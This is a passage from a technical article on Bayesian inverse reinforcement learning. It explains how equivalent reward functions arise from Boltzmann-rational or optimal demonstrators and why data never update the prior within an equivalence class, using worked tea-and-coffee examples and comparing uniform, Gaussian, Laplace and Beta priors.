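# How the prior decides among equivalent rewards in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

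## How behaviour becomes a distribution over rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen to the agent, high for what it wants and low for what it avoids. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists among the uses of inverse reinforcement learning the study of animal behaviour and engineering tasks whose reward is hard to write down by hand. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) infers a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single best guess. It needs a prior, which is a distribution over rewards chosen before seeing any behaviour, and a model of how the observed agent, called the demonstrator, chooses its actions. Bayes' rule then uses the model and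 the observed behaviour to update the prior.

Many different reward functions predict the same behaviour, so we cannot tell them apart however much of that behaviour we observe. A Bayesian estimate still gives each of them a probability, but the prior alone determines their relative probabilities. Whether this matters depends on how the estimate is used. It may not matter at all to someone who only wants to copy the demonstrator in the same surroundings.

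### Decisions, returns and the inverse problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and lands in a next state s' with a probability τ(s' | s, a) that depends on nothing but s and a. The step pays a reward R(s, a, s'). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a whole run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

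G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The optimal value Q*(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a now, and acts optimally from then on. Write V*(s) for the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions, and the definition becomes a recursion:

Q*(s, a) = expected value, over s', of R(s, a, s') + γ V*(s')

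The optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), measures how much worse action a is than the best action available in state s. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from R and looks for a good policy. The inverse problem starts from a list D of observed state–action pairs and looks for R. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the inverse problem in Bayesian form:

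P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

Here P(R) is the prior and P(R | D) the posterior. The likelihood P(D | R) is where the model of the demonstrator enters. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its total reward (it is not making random moves in order to explore) and that its policy does not change over time. The second assumption lets them treat each observed choice as independent given R, so the likelihood of the whole record is a product over single choices. For a single choice, the now-standard version of their model is

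P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

where the sum runs over all actions b open to the agent in s. Statisticians know this formula as the softmax, and a demonstrator who follows it is Boltzmann-rational. The rationality parameter β, which Ramachandran and Amir write as α, says how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator comes close to perfect.

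The simplest example has one state and two actions. Somebody chooses between tea and coffee every morning, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options, so the gap in Q* equals the gap in reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and β is 1. Under the formula, the person chooses tea on 73% of mornings. If the reward for tea is 2, they choose it on 88%. How often they choose coffee is therefore evidence of how strongly they prefer tea, whereas if they never chose coffee, we would learn only which drink they like better.

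The denominator in the softmax depends on R, so it must be kept when comparing rewards. Ramachandran and Amir include a normalising constant in their likelihood, but they then fold it into the overall constant of the posterior, and their proof that the sampling algorithm converges quickly uses α times the sum of the observed Q* values alone as the log-density. Without the denominator, a reward can gain likelihood just by being larger. Adding 1 to the reward of every state raises every Q* by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. With ten observations and α = 1, the raised reward would have e¹⁰⁰ times the likelihood of the original, although both predict the same choices. The denominator cancels this increase, so the two rewards have equal likelihood. Everything below assumes the normalised version.

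*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) also derives the softmax, but from a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. Before each choice, a random shock that the observer cannot see changes the value of every action, and the agent takes the action that then has the highest value. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side), the choice probabilities follow a softmax. Economists call this model dynamic discrete choice and have used it for decades to infer, for example, workers' preferences from the jobs they accept. Kang's values differ from Q* only in that they account for future shocks, while Q* assumes optimal action after the present step. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting behaviour the maximum causal entropy policy. An observer therefore cannot tell from the choices alone whether their randomness comes from errors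 or from passing reasons that the observer cannot see.

### One behaviour, several rewards

Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution over rewards because a record of behaviour typically holds too little information to identify a single one. They illustrate this with a problem that has four states, s₀ to s₃, and two actions. The demonstrator takes action a₁ in every state. In s₁, that action leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.4 and moves it to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. All other transitions are deterministic.

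A high reward at s₁ would explain why the policy keeps trying to return there. A high reward at s₂ would also explain it, because the agent has a 30% chance of reaching s₂ on each attempt from s₁. The same is true of s₃. Ramachandran and Amir therefore count at least three reasonable kinds of reward function, and a method that returned only one would leave out the others.

How much ambiguity remains depends on the assumed relation between reward and behaviour, and can be worked out exactly. If the demonstrator in the example is perfect and always takes a₁, the three explanations fit equally well however long we observe it. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes takes a₂, and how often it does so in each state will generally depend on whether it wants s₁ or s₂, so we could tell the two apart from a long enough record.

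### Equivalence classes and the changes that generate them

For a fixed demonstrator model and environment, two reward functions are equivalent if the model predicts the same behaviour from both. This sorts reward functions into equivalence classes. Even unlimited data can reveal at most which class contains the true reward. This class is the identified part of the reward, written φ.

The easiest way to describe a class of equivalent rewards is to list the changes that turn one reward in the class into another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) lists these changes for most of the commonly used data sources. Three kinds of change cover the cases that matter here.

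Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero in any terminal states. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the hallway and 0 in the kitchen. Stepping from kitchen to hallway then adds 9 to the reward, and stepping back subtracts 10, so the round trip changes the return by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Along any path, the Φ of each state reached is added at one step and subtracted at the next, with the same discount. Only the starting term remains, so every run from s₀ has its return changed by −Φ(s₀). Q*(s, a) therefore becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) for every action in s, which leaves the comparison between actions unchanged. Every policy's expected return also shifts by the same amount, so the comparison between policies is unchanged too. If Φ is the same number k everywhere, shaping adds the constant (γ − 1)k to every reward. This is why tea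 at 5 and coffee at 4 predict the same 73% as tea at 1 and coffee at 0.

Successor redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping its expected reward fixed. For example, a fair coin toss that gives a reward of 1 on either side is equivalent to one that gives 2 for heads and 0 for tails. The reward for an impossible transition can take any value, since it never contributes to an expectation.

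Positive scaling multiplies the reward by a positive number, as when someone restates a salary in cents instead of dollars. It never changes which policy is best, but it changes how a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves, because the softmax depends on how far apart the actions' values are. Doubling the rewards for tea and coffee raises the person's probability of choosing tea from 73% to 88%.

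### What each kind of demonstrator gives away

Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution.

Taking logarithms of the action probabilities in a state and subtracting the largest one gives β times the optimal advantage of each action, because the most probable action is also the best and its advantage is zero. Dividing by β recovers A* exactly. Now suppose two rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same A*. Shaping R₁ with Φ(s) = V₁*(s) − V₂*(s), the difference between their optimal values, makes its Q* equal to that of R₂. Q* fixes the expected reward of every state–action pair, because the expected reward of taking a in s is Q*(s, a) minus γ times the expected V* of the next state. Two rewards with the same Q* can therefore differ only in how they spread that expected reward over successor states.

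Such a class can be large. With 10 states, 4 actions and no terminal states, a reward that depends on s, a and s' has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 free numbers. The demonstrator's policy has only 30, since the four probabilities in each state must sum to one. Even if the policy is known perfectly, 370 dimensions of the reward remain undetermined, 360 from redistribution and 10 from shaping. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is no longer possible, and 10 of 40 dimensions remain undetermined. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend on the state alone, partly to avoid overfitting. In a typical environment this also rules out most shaping, because the shaped reward would usually depend on where the action leads. Skalse and colleagues point out that a constant shift is still possible in a discounted process without terminal states. Restricting what the reward may depend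 on therefore shrinks the class, but it relies on the assumption that the true reward has that form.

Optimal behaviour leaves the reward far less determined. Skalse and colleagues prove that even a record of every optimal action in every state determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. Such a transformation gives each state s any number Ψ(s) as its new optimal value. It then sets the rewards so that each optimal action's reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s), while the total for every other action is lower by any amount. For example, if somebody always drinks tea, coffee may be worth slightly less to them or a thousand times less. Shaping, redistribution and scaling are all special cases of these transformations.

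The condition that the record shows every optimal action also matters. If a perfect demonstrator may break ties by always picking the same action, an action that never appears might be just as good as the one that does. A reward of zero everywhere then fits any behaviour, as Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000. Under the softmax with β above zero, a demonstrator with zero reward picks all actions equally often, so a few dozen observations will usually be enough to refute a zero reward.

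Skalse and Abate restate these theorems and judge how much the remaining ambiguity matters by whether all the rewards in a class rank all policies in the same order. They show that two rewards give the same ranking in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and scaling. Boltzmann-rational data therefore always determine the ranking, but optimal behaviour does so only in worlds as small as the one with just tea and coffee. If cocoa is also on the menu, a person who always drinks tea reveals nothing about how they rank coffee against cocoa.

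| Model of the demonstrator | Changes the data cannot detect | What all rewards in a class agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β known | Shaping, redistribution | Ranking of all policies, and the gaps in expected return between them |
| Boltzmann-rational, β unknown | Shaping, redistribution, scaling | Ranking of all policies |
| Optimal, every optimal action shown | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Which policies are optimal |
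| Optimal, some optimal actions possibly missing | Wider still; zero reward fits everything | Not even which policies are optimal |

These equivalences are specific to the environment in which the demonstrator acted. Redistribution preserves behaviour only under that environment's transition probabilities, and shaping preserves it only under the same discount factor, so rewards in the same class can imply different behaviour in another environment.

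### The size of a class is a modelling choice

The row for unknown β follows from the softmax, where β and R appear only as a product. Doubling the reward and halving β changes no probability, so behaviour determines the scale of the reward only if β is known. If β is unknown, the class of equivalent rewards also includes positive rescalings. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a fixed number for simplicity, while noting that strictly the probabilities should be conditional on it. Skalse and Abate prove that a mistaken β only rescales the inferred reward, and that it is the only error in the behavioural model that is sure to preserve the ranking of policies. For example, an analyst who assumes β is 1 when it is 2 will infer rewards twice as large as the true ones, but will still rank policies correctly.

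Suppose an analyst is confident only that the demonstrator takes the best action most often and takes every other action sometimes. Skalse and Abate show that fitting the Boltzmann model will still recover the right optimal policies, but is not guaranteed to rank the other policies correctly. The extra information that Boltzmann-rational data seem to give, about how much worse the second-best action is than the best, therefore depends entirely on the assumption that errors become rarer as they lose more reward, in exactly the way the softmax specifies. Skalse and colleagues observe that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

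The same record of a person's behaviour leaves a small class of equivalent rewards under one likelihood and an enormous one under another, and only the prior distinguishes the rewards within a class. An analyst who replaces the softmax with a weaker assumption about errors therefore relies more on the prior, even though the prior itself has not changed.

### Uncertainty that shrinks and uncertainty that stays

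A posterior over rewards is wide for two unrelated reasons. Finite data leave the action probabilities uncertain, and different rewards can produce the same action probabilities. In the drinks example with β = 1, the estimated gap between the rewards for tea and coffee has a standard error of about 0.23 after a hundred mornings and about 0.02 after ten thousand. The extra mornings don't help distinguish rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 5 and 4, because the gap is the same.

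*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives this contrast a general form, although for a related model. It studies maximum-entropy demonstrators over a finite horizon, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and estimates the weights directly, without a prior. The squared error of the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, so halving the error itself takes about four times as many demonstrations. The error is measured using the curvature of the loss function. This curvature may be zero in some directions, which are the same whatever the true weights are, and changing the weights along them leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged. The 1/n rate holds if no such directions exist, or after rewards that differ only along them have been merged into one class. It therefore describes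 how fast the class can be identified from data, and there is no corresponding rate for identifying a reward within the class.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator eventually tries every action, so in the long run its demonstrations cover every state it can reach. Only rewards for unreachable transitions stay completely unconstrained. An optimal demonstrator, however, never leaves its preferred paths. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards of states it could reach but does not visit can then vary widely, mainly provided that no detour becomes worth taking. More demonstrations from the same optimal demonstrator would not narrow a wide posterior for these unvisited states.

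## Why data never correct the prior inside a class

Under Bayes' rule, the relative probability of two equivalent rewards stays the same as in the prior, however many demonstrations are observed. The proof is short and uses only the definition of a class, so it holds for any model of the demonstrator.

### From the likelihood to the posterior

Write φ(R) for the class that contains R. All rewards in a class predict the same behaviour, so the likelihood depends on the class alone:

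P(D | R) = L(φ(R))

The prior splits in a similar way. Drawing a reward from p(R) amounts to drawing a class from p(φ) and then drawing a reward inside that class from p(R | φ). Multiplying the two parts of the prior by the likelihood gives

p(R | D) ∝ L(φ) p(φ) × p(R | φ), with φ = φ(R)

The data enter only through L(φ), which multiplies every reward in a class by the same number. Adding up over a whole class gives p(φ | D) ∝ L(φ) p(φ), because p(R | φ) sums to one there. Dividing the posterior of R by the posterior of its class then leaves p(R | φ, D) = p(R | φ). The data move probability between classes, and inside each class the within-class prior still holds. Averaging over the classes gives the full posterior:

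p(R | D) = ∫ p(R | φ) p(φ | D) dφ

*Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) works through a small case with three parameter values and two possible observations. In a version about drinks, the parameter values are three candidate rewards. Reward A implies that a person chooses tea on half of all mornings, while B and C both imply tea on a third of them, so B and C form a class. Suppose the prior gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.6 and C 0.2. After one morning with tea, the probabilities are 0.27, 0.55 and 0.18. If the person chooses coffee instead, they are 0.16, 0.63 and 0.21. Either way, B remains three times as probable as C. If the person goes on to choose tea on a third of a thousand mornings, the probability of A falls to nearly zero, and B and C settle at 0.75 and 0.25.

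This argument is much older than Bayesian IRL. Economists use it for partially identified models, in which even unlimited data confine a parameter to a set of values (the identified set) without singling one out. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) studied Bayesian inference in such models in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*. In an earlier working paper (2009), they trace the decomposition back at least to Kadane (1974), who emphasised that one can derive the posterior entirely in terms of φ. They also credit Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, with stressing that the distribution inside a class receives no update. Kadane also observed that identification is a property of the likelihood, so it is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. Changing the prior changes the probabilities of the rewards in a class, but B and C still predict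 the same mornings.

Analysts rarely specify p(R | φ) directly. They choose a prior over whole rewards, which determines the prior within each class, sometimes in a form that nobody has examined. Moon and Schorfheide's application is close to inverse reinforcement learning because it infers payoffs from choices. Two firms decide whether to enter a market, and an economist sees how often both enter, neither enters, or each enters alone. The model has four profit parameters, plus a probability for which firm enters when the market has room for only one. With five unknowns and three free frequencies, a two-dimensional set of profit parameters fits the data equally well. The priors are on the profit parameters and the selection probability, so Moon and Schorfheide's *Supplement* (2012) has to change variables, compute the Jacobian and run a sampling algorithm to find what they imply inside the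 identified set. Their article recommends reporting the identified set and information about this conditional prior alongside any credible set.

### The two-action example

Tea and coffee are enough to show every term of the decomposition. Call the reward for tea r₁ and the reward for coffee r₂. With β at 1 again, the softmax reduces to

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r₁ − r₂

Only the difference d = r₁ − r₂ affects behaviour, so d is the identified part φ. Each class is a line in the plane of possible rewards, such as all pairs with d = 1. The midpoint m = (r₁ + r₂)/2 gives a reward's position on its line. d and m determine both rewards, since r₁ = m + d/2 and r₂ = m − d/2.

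If r₁ and r₂ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance σ², their difference d has prior variance 2σ² and their midpoint m has prior variance σ²/2. The covariance of d and m is half the variance of r₁ minus half the variance of r₂, which is zero. Because d and m are jointly normal, they are therefore independent (under other priors, the spread of m can depend on d). The within-class prior is thus the same normal distribution on every line, with variance σ²/2, and the posterior of m equals its prior after any number of mornings.

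In the table, σ and the true difference are both 1. The figures for 10 mornings or more use the normal approximation to the posterior of d.

| Mornings observed | Standard deviation of d | Standard deviation of m | Standard deviation of r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The variance of r₁ is σ²/2 plus a quarter of the remaining variance of d. Data shrink the second term toward zero but don't change the first. They also make the two rewards strongly correlated, at about 0.95 after 100 mornings, so if tea is worth more than expected, coffee is too.

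In the limit, r₁ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71, and its 90% credible interval (a range containing 90% of the posterior probability) runs from −0.66 to 1.66. The data have not excluded any value of r₁, since every number is the tea reward of some pair with a difference of 1. If the true rewards are 5 for tea and 4 for coffee, the true r₁ is more than six posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean. An analyst who checks the fitted model against the person's choices will not detect this error, because the model predicts those choices correctly.

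Some conclusions don't depend on the within-class prior, because they hold for every reward in a class or for none. "Tea is better than coffee" is true along the whole line d = 1, so its posterior probability approaches 1 under any reasonable prior. "Tea is worth more than 3" is true for only part of each line, so assigning it a probability requires a within-class prior. Kline and Tamer (2016) build a method on this distinction in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, and inferring utility functions from observed behaviour is one of their motivating cases. They use only the posterior of the identified part to compute the probability that every utility function consistent with the data has some property, or that at least one does, so they need no prior over the utility functions themselves. Assigning a probability to the property itself does require such a prior if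 the property varies within the class, and Kline and Tamer note that this prior continues to affect the answer however large the sample.

### What unlimited data leave behind

Moon and Schorfheide prove a general form of the pattern in the table. Let θ be the quantity of interest, such as r₁, and let φ̂ be the estimate of φ from n observations. Under their conditions, the L1 distance (the total area between two densities) between the posterior of θ and p(θ | φ̂), the within-class prior at the estimated φ, goes to zero as n grows. The same holds with the true φ in place of φ̂.

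The result depends mainly on two conditions. First, the posterior of φ must become approximately normal and concentrate around the truth, as it does in well-behaved models with a finite number of parameters. Second, the within-class prior must change smoothly with φ, so that neighbouring classes have similar distributions inside them. The posterior of θ is an average of within-class priors over the values of φ that are still plausible. With enough data, these values lie within about 1/√n of φ̂, where smoothness makes the within-class priors, and therefore their average, nearly equal to the one at φ̂. For the posterior probability of a given set, the working paper bounds the remaining error by a constant divided by √n.

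Their simplest example has a parameter θ that must lie between φ and φ + λ, where λ is a known length. A survey with 10% non-respondents has nearly this form. Here φ is the share of the whole sample who answered yes, and θ is the share who would have said yes if everybody had answered. θ can be anywhere from φ, if all the non-respondents would have said no, to φ + 0.10, if they would all have said yes. A larger survey with the same response rate estimates φ more precisely, but the interval for θ stays 10 percentage points wide.

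Moon and Schorfheide use a uniform prior for the position of θ inside the interval. The exact posterior density, for normal data with variance 1, is

p(θ | D) = (1/λ) [ N(√n(θ − φ̂)) − N(√n(θ − φ̂ − λ)) ]

where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It has a single peak in the middle of the estimated interval. As n grows, the bracket approaches 1 inside the interval and 0 outside it, and the density flattens into a box of height 1/λ, which is the uniform within-class prior again.

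Suppose 40% of a large sample answered yes, with a standard error of half a point. The identified set is then roughly 40% to 50%. The central 90% credible interval, about 40.5% to 49.5%, lies strictly inside it. This interval excludes the possibility that fewer than about 5% or more than about 95% of the non-respondents would say yes. The data contain no answers from non-respondents, so this exclusion comes from the uniform prior. A 90% confidence interval, built to contain the true value in at least 90% of repeated samples wherever that value lies, runs from about 39.4% to 50.6%. It extends beyond the identified set at both ends because it must also allow for a true value at the edge of the set.

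For an ordinary parameter that data can determine, credible and confidence intervals coincide in large samples. Here the gap between them grows relative to the sampling error. In large surveys, the credible interval nearly always misses the true θ if it lies at the edge of the identified set, and nearly always contains it if it lies near the middle. Its 90% coverage is correct on average over true values drawn from the prior. Moon and Schorfheide also construct a confidence interval from a likelihood averaged over the uniform prior, and get almost the same wide interval. The two kinds of interval therefore differ because the confidence interval guarantees its coverage for every value of θ, and using a prior in the calculation does not remove the difference.

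The theorem applies to r₁ in the drinks example, but not quite in this form to the pair (r₁, r₂). The within-class prior at φ̂ puts all its probability on a single line, whereas the posterior from finite data spreads its probability over a thin band around that line. The overlap has zero area however thin the band gets, so the L1 distance never shrinks. Instead, the band narrows onto the line, and the probability along it follows the within-class prior. The working paper treats a similar case, in which the full parameter vector determines φ exactly. There the smallest credible region of the type considered contains the whole estimated identified set, though credible intervals for each component can lie inside that component's identified set. A credible interval for the reward of one action can therefore leave out values that the data allow, even when a region for the whole reward function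 does not.

### How an unidentified quantity can still move

In the table, the posterior mean of r₁ rose from 0 to 0.5 and its standard deviation fell from 1.00 to 0.71, although no data can determine r₁. Both changes came from learning d, because r₁ and d are dependent under the prior. Data cannot change the distribution given the class, but they can greatly change the marginal distribution, which averages over classes.

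Even the midpoint m will move if the prior correlates it with d. Suppose the analyst is less sure about tea than about coffee, and gives r₁ a standard deviation of 2 and r₂ a standard deviation of 1. The covariance of m and d is now (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and the variance of d is 5. Once the analyst has learned from the data that d is 1, the expected midpoint is 1.5/5 = 0.3, so tea has an expected reward of 0.8 and coffee −0.2. The standard deviation of m also falls, from 1.12 to 0.89. An analyst with the two standard deviations swapped would infer 0.2 for tea and −0.8 for coffee from the same data. The first analyst concludes that the person likes tea and the second that the person dislikes coffee, and the data can't be used to determine which of them is right.

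In San Martín and González's general account, the posterior mean of any unidentified quantity is its mean given φ, averaged over the posterior of φ, so the data affect it only through φ. They warn that readers may mistake the resulting estimate for evidence about the unidentified quantity itself. Their example is a diagnostic test of unknown accuracy, given to people whose true condition can't be checked. The data show only the share of positive results. If 20% test positive, the prevalence may be 20% with a perfect test, or 12.5% with a test that is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A Bayesian program will still report a posterior mean for the prevalence, and the posterior may be considerably narrower than the prior.

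*How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (Gelman and Goodrich, 2014) discusses measuring how well data inform a quantity by how far its posterior has moved from its prior. This measures how much an analyst's opinion has changed, but it cannot show whether more data would settle the matter or whether another analyst would have moved in the same direction, as the two opposite conclusions about tea demonstrate.

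A prior can also remove the ambiguity by assumption. If the analyst fixes the reward for coffee at exactly 0, then r₁ = d, and the data determine the reward for tea completely. Concentrating the prior for coffee near 0 is not enough. With a prior standard deviation of 0.01 for coffee and 1 for tea, the standard deviation of the reward for coffee stays at about 0.01 however much data arrive. According to San Martín and González, whether a parameter is identified in their Bayesian sense can depend on which values the prior rules out, but not on how it weighs the rest. They call such exclusions dogmatic constraints. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, find models in which a prior identifies an otherwise unidentified parameter without such constraints. In those models the identified part is infinite-dimensional, and the other parameter governs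 the prior distribution from which it comes. They find that with a finite number of parameters, only a degenerate prior can do this, and the identification is then artificial.

### When the prior has no finite total

An analyst could try to avoid this with a flat prior, which gives every pair (r₁, r₂) the same density. Such a prior is improper, meaning that its total over the infinite plane is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. In many problems this does no harm. For example, the likelihood for the mean of normally distributed measurements falls off so quickly in both directions that the posterior still has a finite total.

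With unidentified rewards there is no fall-off along the class. Using d and m as coordinates, the total of the posterior is

∫ L(d) dd × ∫ dm

and the second integral is infinite, however many mornings have gone into L(d). The posterior is a ridge that runs for ever along the line of equivalent rewards at constant height. Questions such as "how probable is it that tea has a positive reward?" have no answer. Stan's *Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter in the guide to that program for Bayesian computation, shows the same ridge in a regression with two redundant intercepts. Goodrich's view of such models, in the discussion with Gelman, is simply that "there is no Bayesian inference" in them.

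Software won't necessarily report an error. A simple sampler proposes a small random step from the current reward to another, then accepts or rejects it by comparing their densities. Steps along the ridge leave the density unchanged, so the sampler always accepts them, and m wanders without limit. The values of m from any finite run still have an average and a standard deviation, but both depend on where the sampler started and when it stopped.

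A very wide proper prior avoids the infinite total, but the data still can't decide among rewards in the same class. With σ = 1,000, the posterior standard deviation of r₁ is still about 707 after ten thousand mornings. Gelman describes such ridges as weakly identified, or identified by the prior but not by the likelihood.

With a flat prior on d and a proper prior on m, the posterior is proper once the person has chosen each drink at least once. If the record contains fifty teas and no coffee, the likelihood approaches 1 as d goes to infinity, and its integral over d is again infinite. So even an identified quantity can need a proper prior. A single morning with coffee would remove that need for d, whereas m needs a proper prior whatever the person chooses.

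### No real difficulty, and no free lunch

Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach". In the longer passage that Gustafson reprints in *Concluding Thoughts*, Lindley also states, three years before Kadane's paper, that the conditional distribution of the unidentified parameter will be the same before and after the data. He adds that the marginal distribution typically does change, and that when the prior has strong associations between parameters, data can inform a parameter they do not involve.

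He is right that the method doesn't need to be changed. A proper prior gives a proper posterior whether or not the model is identified, and that posterior is a consistent basis for decisions. The likelihood alone gives no single best estimate of r₁, so anyone relying on it must either impose a constraint or report the whole class. Florens and Simoni also argue that sampling algorithms can explore an unidentified model more efficiently than one with identifying restrictions.

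Poirier grants that a Bayesian analysis is possible under a proper prior, but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the marginal prior and the marginal posterior are identical. In the symmetric drinks example, m is such a quantity. When tea had the larger prior variance, the choices did change the distribution of m, but no record of choices can change the distribution of the weighted average 0.2r₁ + 0.8r₂, because it has zero covariance with d under that prior. An analyst can choose a prior under which any particular quantity of interest responds to the data, but the distribution of some other combination of the rewards will then remain unchanged.

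The two statements are compatible, since Lindley is talking about whether the calculation can be done and Poirier about what one learns from it. Part of the difficulty is the word "identification" itself. *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian* describes a long debate over how Bayesian theory should treat identification, with no agreement at first on whether it involved the prior, the likelihood or the posterior. Gelman begins from the broad definition that a Bayesian model is identified if its posterior is proper. The drinks example with normal priors has no identification problem under that definition, so the definition is of little help to anyone who wants to know the reward for tea.

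San Martín and González argue that estimates of unidentified parameters are illusory solutions. In their example with three parameter values, they recommend merging the two that predict the same data, so that the question of which is true no longer arises. Merging rewards B and C in this way loses nothing if the goal is to predict the person's next drink. But Florens and Simoni give two reasons for keeping a parameter larger than its identified part: it may be the natural place to express prior information, and the loss from a decision may depend on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the loss often does depend on it. If a designer wants a machine to act on the inferred reward in new surroundings, the best action there under B may differ from the best under C, and merging the two would not determine which action to take. The designer then needs some way to choose between B and C, whether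 a single prior or a set of priors, as in Giacomini and Kitagawa's *Robust Bayesian inference for set identified models*.

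## What uniform, Gaussian, Laplace, Beta and structured priors favour

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed four priors for each state's reward, and many later papers have kept to them. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists three of the four as options and leaves the effects of alternative priors to future work. In small examples, one can calculate exactly which rewards each prior favours within an equivalence class.

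### Four densities and the reasons for them

When they have no other information, Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution. They appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the distribution that adds least to what one already knows. The density of a whole reward function is then a product, with one factor p(r) for each state. With the constants corrected, their candidates are:

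Uniform: p(r) = 1 / (2Rmax), for r between −Rmax and Rmax

Gaussian: p(r) = exp(−r² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Laplace: p(r) = exp(−|r| / b) / (2b)

Beta(½, ½): p(r) = 1 / (π√(r(Rmax − r))), for r between 0 and Rmax

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) recommends a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax when there is no prior opinion about the rewards. If Rmax is hard to choose, it suggests a flat density over all rewards. That density gives no proper posterior when the rewards are unidentified. The paper proposes Gaussian and Laplace priors for problems in which most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior for planning problems, in which a few goal states are likely to have high rewards and the other states low or negative ones.

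Two of the paper's printed formulas contain errors. The Laplace density appears as exp(−|r|/2σ)/(2σ), which integrates to 2 instead of 1, and the Beta density lacks its constant, 1/(πRmax). Neither error affects the paper's algorithm, because it uses only ratios of posterior densities, in which constant factors cancel. But if an analyst compared priors by how well they predict the data, the printed Laplace formula would inflate the Laplace prior's score by a factor of 2 for every state, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred states.

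The stated reasons for these priors also match their densities only loosely. Under a Gaussian prior, only 8% of rewards lie within 0.1σ of zero, and under a Laplace prior with the same variance only 13% do, so neither prior gives most states negligible rewards. The Beta(½, ½) prior is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as common as low ones, and it excludes negative rewards. An asymmetric version such as Beta(0.1, 0.9), whose mean is a tenth of Rmax, would be closer to a world with a few goals.

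### The smallest reward in the class

The Gaussian prior is the easiest to analyse inside a class. If the reward depends on the state and action, and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, potential shaping of any one reward generates the whole class. The changes that shaping makes to the reward form a linear space U, because the sum of two such changes, or a multiple of one, is also a shaping change. The class is therefore R₀ + U, where R₀ is any reward in it. This is a flat surface, like the line d = 1 in the drinks example.

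The prior density of a reward function is proportional to exp(−‖R‖² / 2σ²), where ‖R‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Let R* be the reward in the class with the smallest such sum. R* is at right angles to every direction in U, since otherwise a small step along U would make it smaller still. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖R* + u‖² = ‖R*‖² + ‖u‖² for every u in U, and so

p(R* + u) ∝ exp(−‖R*‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖u‖² / 2σ²)

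The first factor is the same for every reward in a class. The second is a Gaussian density for u with mean zero and variance σ² in every direction of U. The within-class prior is therefore centred on the smallest-norm reward in the class, and its spread is the same in every class.

In a discounted process without terminal states, U includes the constant shift, so R* is orthogonal to the vector of ones and its entries sum to zero. For example, suppose somebody can stay in the kitchen or the hallway or move between them, and γ is 0.9. Staying in the kitchen has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0. The smallest-norm equivalent gives 0.75 for staying in the kitchen but penalises everything else, with −0.28 for leaving the kitchen, −0.25 for staying in the hallway and −0.22 for going to the kitchen.

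A Laplace prior instead favours the original reward here, because its density falls as the sum of absolute rewards rises. That sum is 1 for the original reward and 1.50 for R*, and no other reward in the class has a sum as low as 1. With b = 1, the prior density is therefore 1.6 times as high at the original reward as at R*. Under a Gaussian prior with σ = 1, the density is 1.13 times as high at R* as at the original reward.

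If the reward may also depend on the next state, U includes successor redistribution. For example, suppose an action has an expected reward of 1 and two outcomes, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The smallest-norm solution makes each outcome's reward proportional to its probability. This gives 1.10 for the likely outcome and 0.12 for the unlikely one, although the demonstrator's behaviour contains no evidence that the likely outcome is nine times as good.

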